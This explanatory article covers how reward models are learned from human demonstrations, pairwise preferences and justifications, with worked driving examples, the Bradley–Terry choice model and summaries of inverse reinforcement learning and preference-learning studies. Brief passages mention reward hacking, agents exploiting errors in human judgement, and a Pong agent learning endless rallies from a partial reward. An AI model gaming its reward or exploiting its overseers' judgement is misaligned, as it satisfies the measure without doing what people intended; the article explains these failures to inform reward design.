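# Learning reward models from one-shot demonstrations, pairwise preferences and justifications

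## Reward models and the three kinds of feedback

A reward model is a function, learned from human feedback, that estimates how good a person would judge behaviour to be. It gives a numerical score to an action in a given situation or to a whole stretch of behaviour. Engineers use reward models to train robots, simulated vehicles, game-playing programs and language models on tasks for which nobody can write a satisfactory formula for success. People can give feedback by demonstrating the task, choosing between two recorded pieces of behaviour, or explaining their choice.

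### Agents, policies, rewards and returns

Reward models are part of reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from the scores its actions earn. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment (an image of the road, say), takes an action (steer left, brake) and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that gives an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, for each state. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, a segment or clip is a short stretch of a trajectory, and the return is the sum of the rewards along either. Many formulations shrink later rewards using a discount factor between 0 and 1. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, so the reward function alone defines the task.

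In a toy driving example, a car follows a track of tiles with grass on both sides. Three clips of equal length show it driving in different ways. The return of a clip is w1 × (tiles covered) − w2 × (steps on grass), where the weights w1 and w2 reflect what the car's owner wants. Suppose there are only two hypotheses about the owner. Under "speed only", (w1, w2) is (0.5, 0), and under "careful", it is (0.5, 1).

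| Clip | Tiles covered | Steps on grass | Return under "speed only" | Return under "careful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Clip A ranks highest under the first hypothesis and clip B under the second. The owner knows which ranking is right, and a learning program has to infer it from what the owner does or says. The numbers are invented, but the task is a simplified version of the car-racing simulator used in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) for a driving study with real users.

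### Why not write the reward by hand?

Published attempts at real driving suggest that even two weights are harder to set than they look. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied ten closely. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the return of two imaginary trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the trip that ended in a crash the higher return.

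The same team then calculated how many kilometres per collision a car would have to average before each reward function scored driving above staying put. All nine thresholds were below the team's rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Even under the strictest, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that driver would have scored better by driving. (One of the nine was written for a racing game, so road safety is not a fair standard for it.) Trial-and-error design is a plausible source of these flaws. All eight research groups that described their design process had written a weighted sum and then adjusted it until the trained agent looked satisfactory. Weights found this way may suit only one algorithm and one length of training.

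Hand-tuning is also slow. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners, all with a master's degree or doctorate, to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. Participants who saw only the returns of sample clips changed the weights 50 times on average, and agents trained on their final weights touched down on the pad in 20% of test landings. Participants who also saw a running score of how well their weights agreed with an expert's preferences made 44 changes on average, and their agents touched down on the pad in 63% of landings. The size of that gap is very uncertain because one group had five people and the other six, but tuning took dozens of changes on average in both.

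*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) identifies three recurring failures of hand design: redundancy, where two terms count the same outcome; reward hacking, where an agent collects reward without doing what the designer meant; and preference misalignment, where the formula ranks behaviour differently from people. In its proposed remedy, the designer still chooses the terms of a linear formula, but answers to preference questions narrow down the weights.

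Learning a reward is attractive because people who cannot score a drive consistently can often say which of two drives was better. The learned reward can still be wrong. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that researchers still dispute how far human feedback solves the problem, since an agent may learn to exploit errors in human judgement just as it exploits errors in a formula.

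### From feedback to behaviour

Learning a reward model starts with some behaviour and human feedback on it. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that its scores fit the feedback as closely as possible. The fitted model then replaces the missing reward function, and a second algorithm searches for behaviour that scores highly. In the standard version that Kaufmann and colleagues describe, this cycle repeats. People label some clips of the agent's newest behaviour, the reward model improves, and the agent trains further. Because the reward model is separate from the policy, researchers can fit it with ordinary supervised learning and inspect it on its own, and people don't need to be present while the agent trains.

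There are two common ways to turn the scores into actions. One is to train a policy by reinforcement learning, with the reward model supplying the reward at every step. The other is to plan while acting, which requires a world model, a simulator trained on recorded behaviour to predict what follows an action. In model predictive control, a standard planning method, the planner generates many candidate sequences of actions, simulates each with the world model, adds up the rewards from the reward model, and picks the sequence with the highest total. The agent carries out only the first few actions before the planner starts again from the new state. Kazantzidis and colleagues chose planning because it avoids the extra training time. However, planning adds a second source of error, because even a good reward model can lead to bad choices if the world model predicts the outcomes wrongly.

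### Demonstrations, preferences and justifications

A demonstration is behaviour that a person performs to show the agent what to do, as when an owner takes the wheel and drives clip B. Inferring a reward function from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning. A demonstration is rich evidence because it counts against every other way the person might have driven, but Kaufmann and colleagues list several drawbacks. Many different rewards fit the same behaviour, someone has to be able to perform the task well, and the agent has difficulty outperforming the person who taught it. People also often drive differently from how they would want a machine to drive them.

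Pairwise preferences are easier to give than demonstrations because the person needs no skill at the controls. They watch two clips and say which is better, or that the two are equally good. But each answer carries little information. An owner who prefers clip B to clip A may dislike the grass or the fast driving in clip A, and the answer alone doesn't show which. A reward model trained on few answers can easily attribute the preference to the wrong feature.

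A justification is the reason a person gives for a preference, such as "B, because A went onto the grass." It may be a tag from a fixed list, the name of a feature, or free text. It normally accompanies a preference and is useful because it adds what the preference leaves out, namely which difference between the clips mattered, or how much.

Researchers use the word "one-shot" for two different practices. In imitation learning, where agents copy demonstrated behaviour, it refers to a single demonstration of a task. *One-Shot Imitation Learning* (2017) describes a neural network that trains on pairs of demonstrations drawn from many tasks, such as stacking blocks into towers. The network receives one full demonstration and a state from the other, and learns to predict the action the demonstrator took in that state. After training, it should need only one demonstration of a new task. *POIL*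 (2026), a robotics paper, still uses the word in this sense, for transferring a skill from a single demonstration to new scenes. Both papers aim to learn behaviour directly, whereas *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) first infers a reward function, which its method can do even from one noisy demonstration. A one-shot demonstration is therefore a single performance of the task from which the reward must be inferred.

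Kazantzidis and colleagues use "one-shot" differently. In their method, a user drives for a few minutes inside a learned simulator, and the researchers later draw all the clips for judgement from this one session. The term distinguishes their method from those that generate new clips after each update of the reward model. The user is supposed to drive onto the grass now and then, because the reward model needs examples of bad behaviour as well as good. An agent that imitated the session would learn the bad driving too, so "one-shot collection" is a safer name than "one-shot demonstration".

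### How a choice becomes evidence

To learn from any of this, an algorithm needs an assumption about how a person's choices depend on the reward. Nearly all the work uses the same one: people choose an option with probability proportional to exp(beta × return). Written out in full,

P(person chooses c) = exp(beta × return of c) ÷ sum of exp(beta × return) over all the options.

The options depend on the feedback. For a pairwise preference they are the two clips on the screen. For a demonstration they are all the trajectories that the person could have performed, a parallel that Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extended into a unified theory of feedback as choice. With two options the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, in which only the difference in return matters:

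P(first preferred to second) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−beta × (return of first − return of second))).

Beta is the rationality coefficient. At zero the person picks at random, and as beta grows the person almost always picks the option with the highest return. If one clip's return is higher than another's by 1, the chance of choosing it is 50% at beta = 0, about 73% at beta = 1 and about 95% at beta = 3. Mistakes are therefore most likely between clips with nearly equal returns, which is a reasonable model of human judgement. Jeon and colleagues also justify the rule theoretically. Among all the ways of choosing whose average return falls short of the best by a given amount, it has the maximum entropy, which means it makes the fewest further assumptions.

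Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling beta, so we cannot tell from a person's choices alone whether the rewards are large or the person's judgement is steady. Many studies simply set beta to 1, but Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) measured it in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They told people what reward to aim for, collected their feedback, and chose the beta that made that feedback most probable. Five answers for each of four known rewards were enough for a usable estimate.

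They also found that guessing beta too high does more damage than guessing it too low. If the owner mistakenly picks an option whose true return is 2 below the best one, the formula gives that choice a likelihood of at most exp(−2 × beta) under the true reward, which is 0.14 at beta = 1 and about 0.00005 at beta = 5. A program that assumes near-perfect judgement will therefore nearly rule out the true reward after one such mistake. A beta that is too low only makes the program slower to narrow down the candidates. If the owner never errs, the true reward stays among the best-fitting candidates whatever finite beta the program assumes.

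A deeper objection is to the formula's assumption that people judge clips by return, the summed reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In the first, the clip ends before the car hits the wall it is heading for, so the car has lost no reward. In the second, the car escapes a likely crash with a scrape and loses some reward. Return favours the first clip, but most viewers would surely favour the second. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best ones available. In a grid-world task with human judges, regret predicted preferences better than return did, and the rewards learned using regret led to policies that fitted human wishes better. However, computing regret requires knowing the optimal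 policy for a reward that is still being learned. Most systems still use return, so their results have this weakness wherever a clip ends just before the consequences of its actions.

### Three measures of accuracy

Studies of reward learning report accuracy in different ways, and the figures are not interchangeable.

The simplest way to evaluate a learned reward model is to set some labelled pairs aside during training, then count how often the model gives the preferred clip the higher return. Muslimani and colleagues use a similar measure, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It is the number of pairs the model ranks as the person did minus the number it ranks the opposite way, adjusted for ties and scaled to run from −1 to 1. Neither score requires knowledge of the true reward, but both test the model only on the kind of clips that people labelled, and an agent trained on the learned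 reward may reach situations very different from those clips.

A second measure is the true return of the resulting agent. Researchers train or plan with the learned reward, then score the behaviour with the true one, which they usually have only in simulated benchmarks. This measure comes closest to what users care about, but Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that a sound reward model can score badly because the learning algorithm failed to optimise it, and that a faulty one can score well. Suppose a person ranks three states A > B > C and the model has learned A > C > B. The agent goes to A, so the test misses the error. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C instead of B, even though the person ranks C last.

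Gleave and colleagues instead measure the distance between the learned reward and the true one, without involving an agent. The distance, called EPIC, runs from 0 to 1 and ignores three kinds of difference that never change which policy is best. The first is multiplying all rewards by a positive number, so the weights (0.5, 1) and (5, 10) in the driving example are at distance 0. The second is adding a constant to every reward, at least in the endless, discounted tasks they analyse. The third is potential shaping, which gives the agent a bonus for entering promising states that it loses on leaving them. Shaping adds gamma × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward, where gamma is the discount factor and Φ is any function of the state. Over a long trajectory these terms cancel, apart from one that depends only on the starting state.

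The calculation first converts both rewards to a standard form that removes any shaping. It then takes the correlation ρ between the two over a sample of transitions (a state, an action and the state that follows), and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits how much true return an agent can lose by optimising the learned reward, even in an environment with different dynamics. The guarantee depends on the sample covering the transitions that matter. In a sample with no grass, for example, "speed only" and "careful" are identical. A large distance does not prove that the agent will do badly. *STARC* (2023) introduced a family of distances that bound the worst-case loss from above and below.

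In practice, too, a reward model that is closer to the true reward may not produce a better agent. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) compared reward models trained on several kinds of feedback in simulated control tasks and found only a weak relation between how well a model correlated with the true reward and how well the agent trained on it performed.

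## Learning a reward from one demonstration

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from a demonstration to a reward that would explain it. In the driving example, suppose the owner takes the wheel and drives clip B, when clips A and C were also possible. With beta at 1, the choice formula gives each drive these probabilities under the two hypotheses about the owner:

| Clip | Probability under "speed only" | Probability under "careful" |
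|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.21 |

If the program starts with equal probabilities for the two hypotheses, Bayes' rule raises the probability of "careful" from 0.50 to 0.58 ÷ (0.58 + 0.24), or about 0.7.

Clip B has a return of 3 under both hypotheses, so its likelihoods differ only because the owner passed up clip A, which a speed-only owner would have liked better. Clip C's return is also the same under both hypotheses, so driving C would have raised the probability of "careful" to the same 0.70. A demonstration is evidence about a reward only when compared with what the person could have done instead. We can list the alternatives when there are three clips, but a real drive has far too many to list.

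### Scoring one action at a time

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided listing whole drives by treating every step as a separate choice. Their method relies on action values. The action value Q*(s, a) is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. Cutting a corner over the grass may cost reward at once and still have a high action value, because of the tiles that follow. In the normalised form that *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives, the probability of an action is

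P(a in state s) = exp(beta × Q*(s, a)) ÷ sum of exp(beta × Q*(s, b)) over all actions b.

The likelihood of a demonstration is the product of these probabilities over its steps. This assumes that the demonstrator tries to maximise the reward throughout and does not change policy midway, though they may make mistakes at a rate that beta controls. One-shot collection breaks this assumption because the user sometimes drives badly on purpose.

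Ramachandran and Amir's own algorithm treats the divisor in the formula as a constant, although it changes with the reward. In the driving example, this would discard all the evidence, because the numerator for clip B is exp(3) under both hypotheses.

A program cannot list every candidate reward function when each state has its own number to learn, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples. Their algorithm starts from a random reward function and repeatedly proposes a small change. It always accepts a change that makes the reward function more probable given the demonstration and the prior. Otherwise, it accepts with a probability equal to the ratio of the new reward function's probability to the current one's. After many steps, the reward functions it has visited approximate the full distribution. The agent averages them and follows the best policy for the average, which Ramachandran and Amir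 proved has the smallest expected loss. In tests with simulated demonstrators and random simulated environments of 10 to 1,000 states, the method came closer to the true rewards than an earlier algorithm that returned a single reward function.

### Matching feature counts

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, score whole paths instead. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, so a path's return depends only on its feature counts, which in the driving example are tiles covered and steps on grass. The probability of a path is then proportional to exp(weights × counts), the formula behind the table above with beta absorbed into the weights. Among the distributions that reproduce the demonstrator's average counts, this one has the maximum entropy.

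To fit the weights, the algorithm follows the gradient of the log-likelihood, which for each feature is the demonstrated count minus the expected count under the current weights. Under the "careful" weights, the average drive covers 6 tiles and spends 0.42 steps on grass. The owner also covered 6 tiles but spent no steps on grass. The algorithm therefore leaves the tile weight unchanged for now, raises the penalty on grass, recalculates the expected counts and repeats.

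With only clip B to learn from, this process never converges. Any finite penalty on grass leaves clip A some probability, so the predicted time on grass stays above zero and the weights keep growing. The usual remedy is regularisation, which penalises large weights. This stops the growth, but the size of the grass penalty then depends on a setting the engineer chose as well as on the owner's drive.

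Scoring paths and scoring actions can give the same route different probabilities. Suppose three equally good routes join two places, and the first junction offers either route 3 or a road that later splits into routes 1 and 2. The action model gives route 3 a probability of 50% and the others 25% each, while the path model gives each a third. Ziebart and colleagues compared the models on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They trained on about 1,850 trips, far more than one demonstration, and predicted the routes of 7,403 others. On average, the path model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, against 77.3% for the action model and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. The gain over the action model is statistically significant but small.

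### The planning problem inside the loop

Both methods take a lot of computation because they must solve an ordinary planning problem for each candidate reward. A program has to work out how someone with that reward would behave before it can tell how well the reward explains a demonstration. The Bayesian method needs optimal action values for each candidate, while the maximum-entropy method needs predicted feature counts. To compute these counts, the program works backwards from the end of the task, adding up the exponentiated returns of all possible continuations from each state, and then works forwards to find how often the agent would visit each state. This avoids listing every path, but the program must repeat both passes each time the weights change.

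Ramachandran and Amir reduced the amount of planning by keeping the current best policy and replanning only when a change in the reward made another action better. Even so, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues note in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that the basic Bayesian method may have to solve the planning problem thousands of times. Planning even once can be slow. The Bayesian baseline in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) needed 250,000 iterations of a standard planning algorithm to approximate the action values in the paper's larger test problems.

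Bajgar and colleagues reverse the calculation by proposing action values and working out the reward each set implies. This takes little more than a subtraction, because the reward in a state is the action value minus the discounted value of what follows, whereas getting from rewards to action values means solving equations that link all the states. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also works from action values to rewards, but fits an approximate distribution over rewards where Bajgar and colleagues draw samples. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) instead uses preferences between demonstrations, which people have to supply. The first two methods reduce the computation needed for inference, but they don't add any information to the demonstration.

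### Why many rewards fit the same drive

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. That set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, under which all behaviour is equally good. Using probabilities reduces this problem but does not remove it. An owner who cares about nothing would drive clip B a third of the time, more often than an owner who cares only about speed. If we add "indifferent" as a third hypothesis and start with equal probabilities, the demonstration raises the probability of "careful" only to 0.50 and leaves "indifferent" at 0.29.

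Some of the ambiguity is harmless, such as the differences that the EPIC distance ignores. Ambiguity is harmful when rewards that fit the demonstrated drive equally well give different scores to situations the car will meet later. Suppose some tracks have puddles, but none of the three clips contains one. The owner's weight on puddles then doesn't affect any of the returns or the likelihood of the demonstration, so the program learns nothing about that weight from the drive. The program does learn about grass, because the owner could have driven on it and did not.

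A single demonstration passes through a tiny fraction of the states in most environments. It is also evidence against tempting alternatives nearby, as clip B is against clip A. Elsewhere, the learned reward depends on the prior or on how a neural network extrapolates. Even the rewards of states that the demonstrator visits repeatedly can be ambiguous. In an example from Ramachandran and Amir, an agent keeps returning to one state, where its action leads at random to one of three states. A high reward in any of the three would explain the behaviour.

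### Learning a prior from related tasks

People can often guess what someone wants from a single demonstration because they already know what people tend to want. A program needs a prior over rewards to do the same. Ramachandran and Amir wrote theirs by hand. For planning tasks, they suggested a prior under which most states are likely to have low rewards and a few to have high ones. For dungeon games, they suggested one under which neighbouring states tend to have similar rewards. Meta-inverse reinforcement learning learns the prior from demonstrations of other tasks.

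Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, looked for good starting parameters, θ, for a neural network that turns images into rewards. For each training task, their method splits the demonstrations into two groups. It adapts the network to the first group with the maximum-entropy gradient, then measures how probable the adapted reward makes the second group. Training chooses θ to minimise

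sum over tasks of L_second(θ − α × gradient of L_first(θ)),

where L is the negative log-likelihood of a group of demonstrations and α is the step size. On a new task, the network starts from θ and takes a small number of steps towards the new demonstrations. The reward cannot move far from θ, which therefore acts roughly like the centre of a prior.

Xu and colleagues first tested their method on a navigation game seen from above, in which one object was the goal, two others were obstacles, and the agent preferred some terrain to others. After fitting the reward, they rearranged the objects, so a network that had only memorised the route would fail. Their method did well with fewer than ten demonstrations. The alternatives overfitted until they had at least ten, and a reward network trained from scratch needed about 20 to do as well.

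The second test used simulated houses seen from a first-person view, with 1,004 training tasks and five demonstrations of each new task. In each task, the agent had to go to an object or place, or fetch an object and take it somewhere else. The table shows success rates on new tasks in houses from the training set and in unfamiliar houses.

| Method | Go to, known houses | Fetch, known houses | Go to, new houses | Fetch, new houses |
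|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying actions | 8.2% | 0.4% | 12.0% | 3.7% |
| Reward learned from scratch | 87.9% | 42.4% | 89.9% | 48.1% |
| Reward with ordinary pretraining | 83.7% | 37.3% | 89.7% | 38.3% |
| Reward with meta-learned prior | 90.7% | 52.3% | 91.0% | 56.3% |

The learned prior added 8 to 10 percentage points on the fetching tasks and very little on the easier ones. Ordinary pretraining on the same earlier tasks did worse than no pretraining, so more data alone does not explain the gain, and the network had to be trained specifically to adapt quickly. However, these results used five demonstrations rather than one, and the method also requires knowledge of how the environment responds to actions.

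In *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019) inferred the reward for each new task from only one demonstration, without a model of the environment. One network compresses the demonstration into a short code that stands for the task, such as the position of the goal. A second network takes the code, a state and an action, and outputs a reward. An extra term in the training objective keeps the second network's output dependent on the code. To avoid exact planning, they use adversarial training, in which a classifier learns to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the agent's while the agent learns to make the two harder to tell apart. The reward is one component of the classifier.

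In four simulated domains, an agent trained this way imitated new tasks about as well as agents that only copied. The inferred reward helped when Yu and colleagues changed the environment after the demonstration. In one test, they moved a barrier in a maze so that the demonstrated route no longer worked. Copied policies scored between −29.4 and −28.6, while a new agent trained on the inferred reward scored −9.0 and an expert scored −5.4. In the other test, they shortened and disabled two legs of a simulated ant. The copied policies scored between −51 and −28, while the new agent scored 153 and the expert scored 331.

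The comparison is not quite even, because only the new agents could practise in the changed environment. However, agents that practised with rewards from two other methods did no better in the maze than the copied policies, and still had negative scores with the ant, so the quality of the inferred reward also mattered. Even with the better reward, the ant agent scored less than half as much as the expert.

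### One-shot imitation produces no reward

The copied policies in that experiment resemble those of one-shot imitation learning, which needs only one demonstration of a new task but many demonstrations of other tasks beforehand. The network in *One-Shot Imitation Learning* first trained on 140 tasks with 1,000 trajectories each. Given one demonstration of a new block-stacking task, it was almost perfect when there were few blocks to stack and less reliable on longer tasks.

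The network learns only a policy, so it provides no score for comparing two ways of stacking the blocks and nothing that could be used to train a different robot arm. Yu and colleagues add that such a system cannot improve through further trials, whereas an agent with an inferred reward can. Their maze test shows the difference within a single method, since one of the policies that failed came from the same training as the reward that worked.

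### Rewarding closeness to the demonstration

*Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning* (Chiang, Lan and colleagues, 2024) presents TDIL, a method that needs no demonstrations of related tasks, provided the agent can practise in the environment. TDIL addresses a problem with basic inverse reinforcement learning. If only the demonstrated states and actions earn reward, an agent that starts elsewhere gets almost no guidance. Rewarding physical closeness to the demonstrated path gives more guidance but can mislead the agent. In a small grid world, an agent with a distance-based reward got stuck beside the goal, on the wrong side of a wall.

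TDIL instead counts a state as close if the agent could move from it to a demonstrated state in one step. A classifier learns which moves are possible. Its positive examples are pairs of consecutive states from the agent's own practice, and its negative examples are random pairs and real pairs in reverse order. When the agent reaches a new state, the classifier estimates whether each demonstrated state could come next, and the reward is the sum of those estimates. Because the classifier learns from millions of the agent's own moves, it is less likely to overfit than one whose positive examples come from a single demonstration.

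Chiang and colleagues tested two versions on five simulated walking and running tasks. One adds a loss for copying the demonstrator's actions, and the other mixes in a conventional imitation reward. On the humanoid, the hardest of the five, the expert scored 5,855 and the two versions scored 5,758 and 6,302. The best competing method scored 5,499, and direct copying scored 429. Results on the other tasks were also close to the expert's. In a task where a robot hand opens a door, both versions succeeded every time, while the success rates of two leading competing methods stayed below 40% and were mostly zero.

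These scores come from the best version of each agent during training. The researchers picked that version using the true reward, which a real user would not have. When Chiang and colleagues instead picked it using the learned reward alone, dividing the agent's total by the demonstrator's, performance fell by only 2% to 4%.

The closeness reward is not enough by itself, though. Without the copying loss, the average score on the ant task fell from 6,434 to 3,995 and varied widely between runs. The closeness reward also does not fully capture what the person wants. With clip B as the demonstration, it would guide a car back towards the owner's line without representing why the owner kept off the grass. It would be of little use on a new track, where that line does not exist.

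### Signs that the inferred reward is wrong

An agent that succeeds in the demonstrated scene but fails when the scene changes has probably learned something incidental. Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning*, using objects that an agent had to arrange on a flat surface. A demonstration that ends with a triangle between a circle and a square might mean "between them", "close to both", or only "left of the square". For each of eight tasks, they fitted a reward to one demonstration, but agents using these rewards failed to reach the goal in new layouts. The rewards improved greatly once the program could propose other arrangements and ask whether each was acceptable. In a ninth task, with three human participants, the program learned a reward that performed well within 30 such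 questions and identified the one pair of objects that mattered.

Rearranging the scene is therefore a useful test, but some gaps can be predicted without it. Chiang and colleagues left out the other robot-hand tasks because their goals change from one attempt to the next. Every state in a single demonstration has the same goal, so the agent cannot learn what the goal signal means and may repeat the old movement whatever the new goal is.

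Setting beta too high, which places too much trust in the demonstrator, is a harder fault to notice. Researchers do not always choose beta to match the demonstrator. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* used a beta of 1 for its measurements and 5 for its qualitative comparisons, where the higher value gave results closer to human inferences. Most of the experiments above also provide little evidence about human error, because Yu and colleagues and Chiang and colleagues took their demonstrations from trained agents, and a hand-coded program produced the block-stacking demonstrations.

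In the driving example, a careful owner with a beta of 1 would drive as in clip A, including over the grass, about one time in five. If that drive is the only demonstration, the probability of "careful" falls from 0.50 to 0.24. A program that wrongly assumes a beta of 3 would put it below 0.05. Near-certainty after a single drive is therefore a warning sign, because one demonstration cannot distinguish a mistake from a preference.

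## Learning a reward from pairwise preferences

A single drive usually fits several different rewards. The owner can help to separate them without touching the wheel again, by watching two clips and saying which is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, turned this idea into a practical way to train neural networks, and most later work follows the same procedure:

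1. Sample pairs of clips from recorded behaviour.
2. Ask a person which clip in each pair is better. They may also answer "equally good" or "can't tell", and the program discards the "can't tell" answers.
3. Fit the reward model so that its returns predict the answers.
4. If the agent is still learning, let it train on the new reward, then sample fresh pairs from its latest behaviour and repeat.

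### The loss and its gradient

The fitting step uses the Bradley–Terry model to predict P, the probability that the person prefers the first clip. Each answer becomes a label μ, which is 1 if the person chose the first clip, 0 if they chose the second and 0.5 for a tie. If the answers are independent, the probability of the whole set is the product of the individual probabilities. Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into a sum, the cross-entropy loss:

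loss = −sum over pairs of [μ × log P + (1 − μ) × log(1 − P)].

Let d be the return of the first clip minus the return of the second, so that P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−d)) when beta is 1. The slope of log P with respect to d is 1 − P, and the slope of log(1 − P) is −P. For one pair, the slope of the loss is therefore

−μ × (1 − P) + (1 − μ) × P = P − μ.

Each update is proportional to the prediction error, so a surprising answer changes the model a lot, while one it had given a probability of 99% barely changes it.

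Suppose the model starts with the "speed only" weights, (0.5, 0), and the owner prefers clip B to clip A. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.27, so the error is 0.73. Clip B covers two fewer tiles than clip A and spends two fewer steps on grass. With a step size of 0.1, one update lowers the tile weight from 0.5 to 0.35 and raises the grass penalty from 0 to 0.15. The tile weight changes too because the answer alone doesn't show which difference mattered. If the owner then prefers clip B to clip C, which differ only in tiles, the tile weight rises to 0.42 and the grass penalty stays at 0.15.

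### Which pairs separate the hypotheses

We return to the two fixed hypotheses about the owner, each with a starting probability of 0.50. The table shows how likely each answer is under each hypothesis, and each hypothesis's updated probability under Bayes' rule.

| Answer | Probability under "speed only" | Probability under "careful" | Belief in "careful" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
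| B over C | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| A over C | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| C over A | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

"B over A" is about as informative as the demonstration of clip B, which raised the belief to 0.70. "B over C" gives the program no information about the owner's attitude to grass, because that answer is equally likely under both hypotheses. Even a hundred repetitions would leave the belief at 0.50. The same answer was useful earlier, when the tile weight could vary. What the program learns therefore depends on the choice of pairs, and a pair is useful only if the remaining candidate rewards give different probabilities for the answer.

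A choice between two clips has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information. One bit is enough to halve a list of equally likely candidates, so singling out one reward from 1,000 takes about ten answers, even if every question splits the remaining candidates evenly and the owner never errs. Real answers provide much less information. On average, asking about clips A and B yields 0.16 bits about which hypothesis is right, asking about A and C yields 0.13, and asking about B and C yields none.

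### What the answers leave open

The predicted answers depend only on the difference in return between the two clips, so adding 10 to the reward for every step doesn't change them when the clips are equally long. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that the absolute value of such a reward has no probabilistic meaning.

This is harmless when every episode has the same length, but not when the agent's behaviour determines when the episode ends. Knox and colleagues give the example of a task whose reward is −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal. If the learned reward is +1 per step instead, it predicts the same preferences between clips of equal length, yet the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing variable-length episodes from their tasks.

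Perfectly consistent answers can make a reward harder to learn. In another example from Knox and colleagues, an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. A person who judges outcomes without error always ranks winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is 11, but both prizes produce the same answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people's mistakes provide the missing information, because people err more often when two returns are close.

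A label also applies to a whole clip and doesn't identify which step was responsible for it. Return is the sum of the step rewards, so the error P − μ has the same weight in the update to every step's reward. After "B over A", the update lowers the reward for everything the car did in clip A, including its good driving before it reached the grass. A neural network can learn that the grass was the problem only if similar driving also appears in preferred clips.

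Shorter clips would narrow this down, but they are harder to judge. When Christiano and colleagues replaced clips with single frames in simulated robotics tasks, performance fell so much that they would have needed many more comparisons to make up for it. People also needed some time to understand what was happening in even a very short clip, so shortening clips further saved little effort.

### The 2017 experiments

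Christiano and colleagues hid the true reward from their agents and hired contractors to compare clips one to two seconds long. The contractors were given only a sentence or two describing each task, and typically took three to five seconds per pair. For behaviours that had no existing reward function, the researchers compared the clips themselves.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
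| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Usually only slightly worse than with error-free simulated answers |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most, but failure to pass the first level of Qbert |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips with upright landings, from under an hour of labelling |
| Driving level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | Success for much of each episode, with confusion when the background changed |

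With 700 simulated answers per robotics task, agents nearly matched those trained on the true reward. With 1,400, they did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, probably because the learned reward also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to success, which guided the agent earlier. Spreading credit over a whole clip can therefore help as well as mislead. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. The human results are less certain because each came from a single training run, while the others are averages of three or five.

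The experiments also showed that the procedure has to be repeated during training. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model learned only part of the true reward. In the game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies. Kazantzidis and colleagues use one-shot collection, which runs the same risk unless the session already contains the kinds of behaviour the finished agent might produce.

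Human labelling was already cheap enough to be practical. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing time to train an Atari agent.

### Training and testing reward models for language models

Language-model developers use the same loss, with two responses to a prompt in place of two clips. They take a trained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. The model usually computes this number at the end of the response, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Prompts vary far more than the situations in a robotics task, so the datasets are much larger. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) began with about 109,000 preference pairs.

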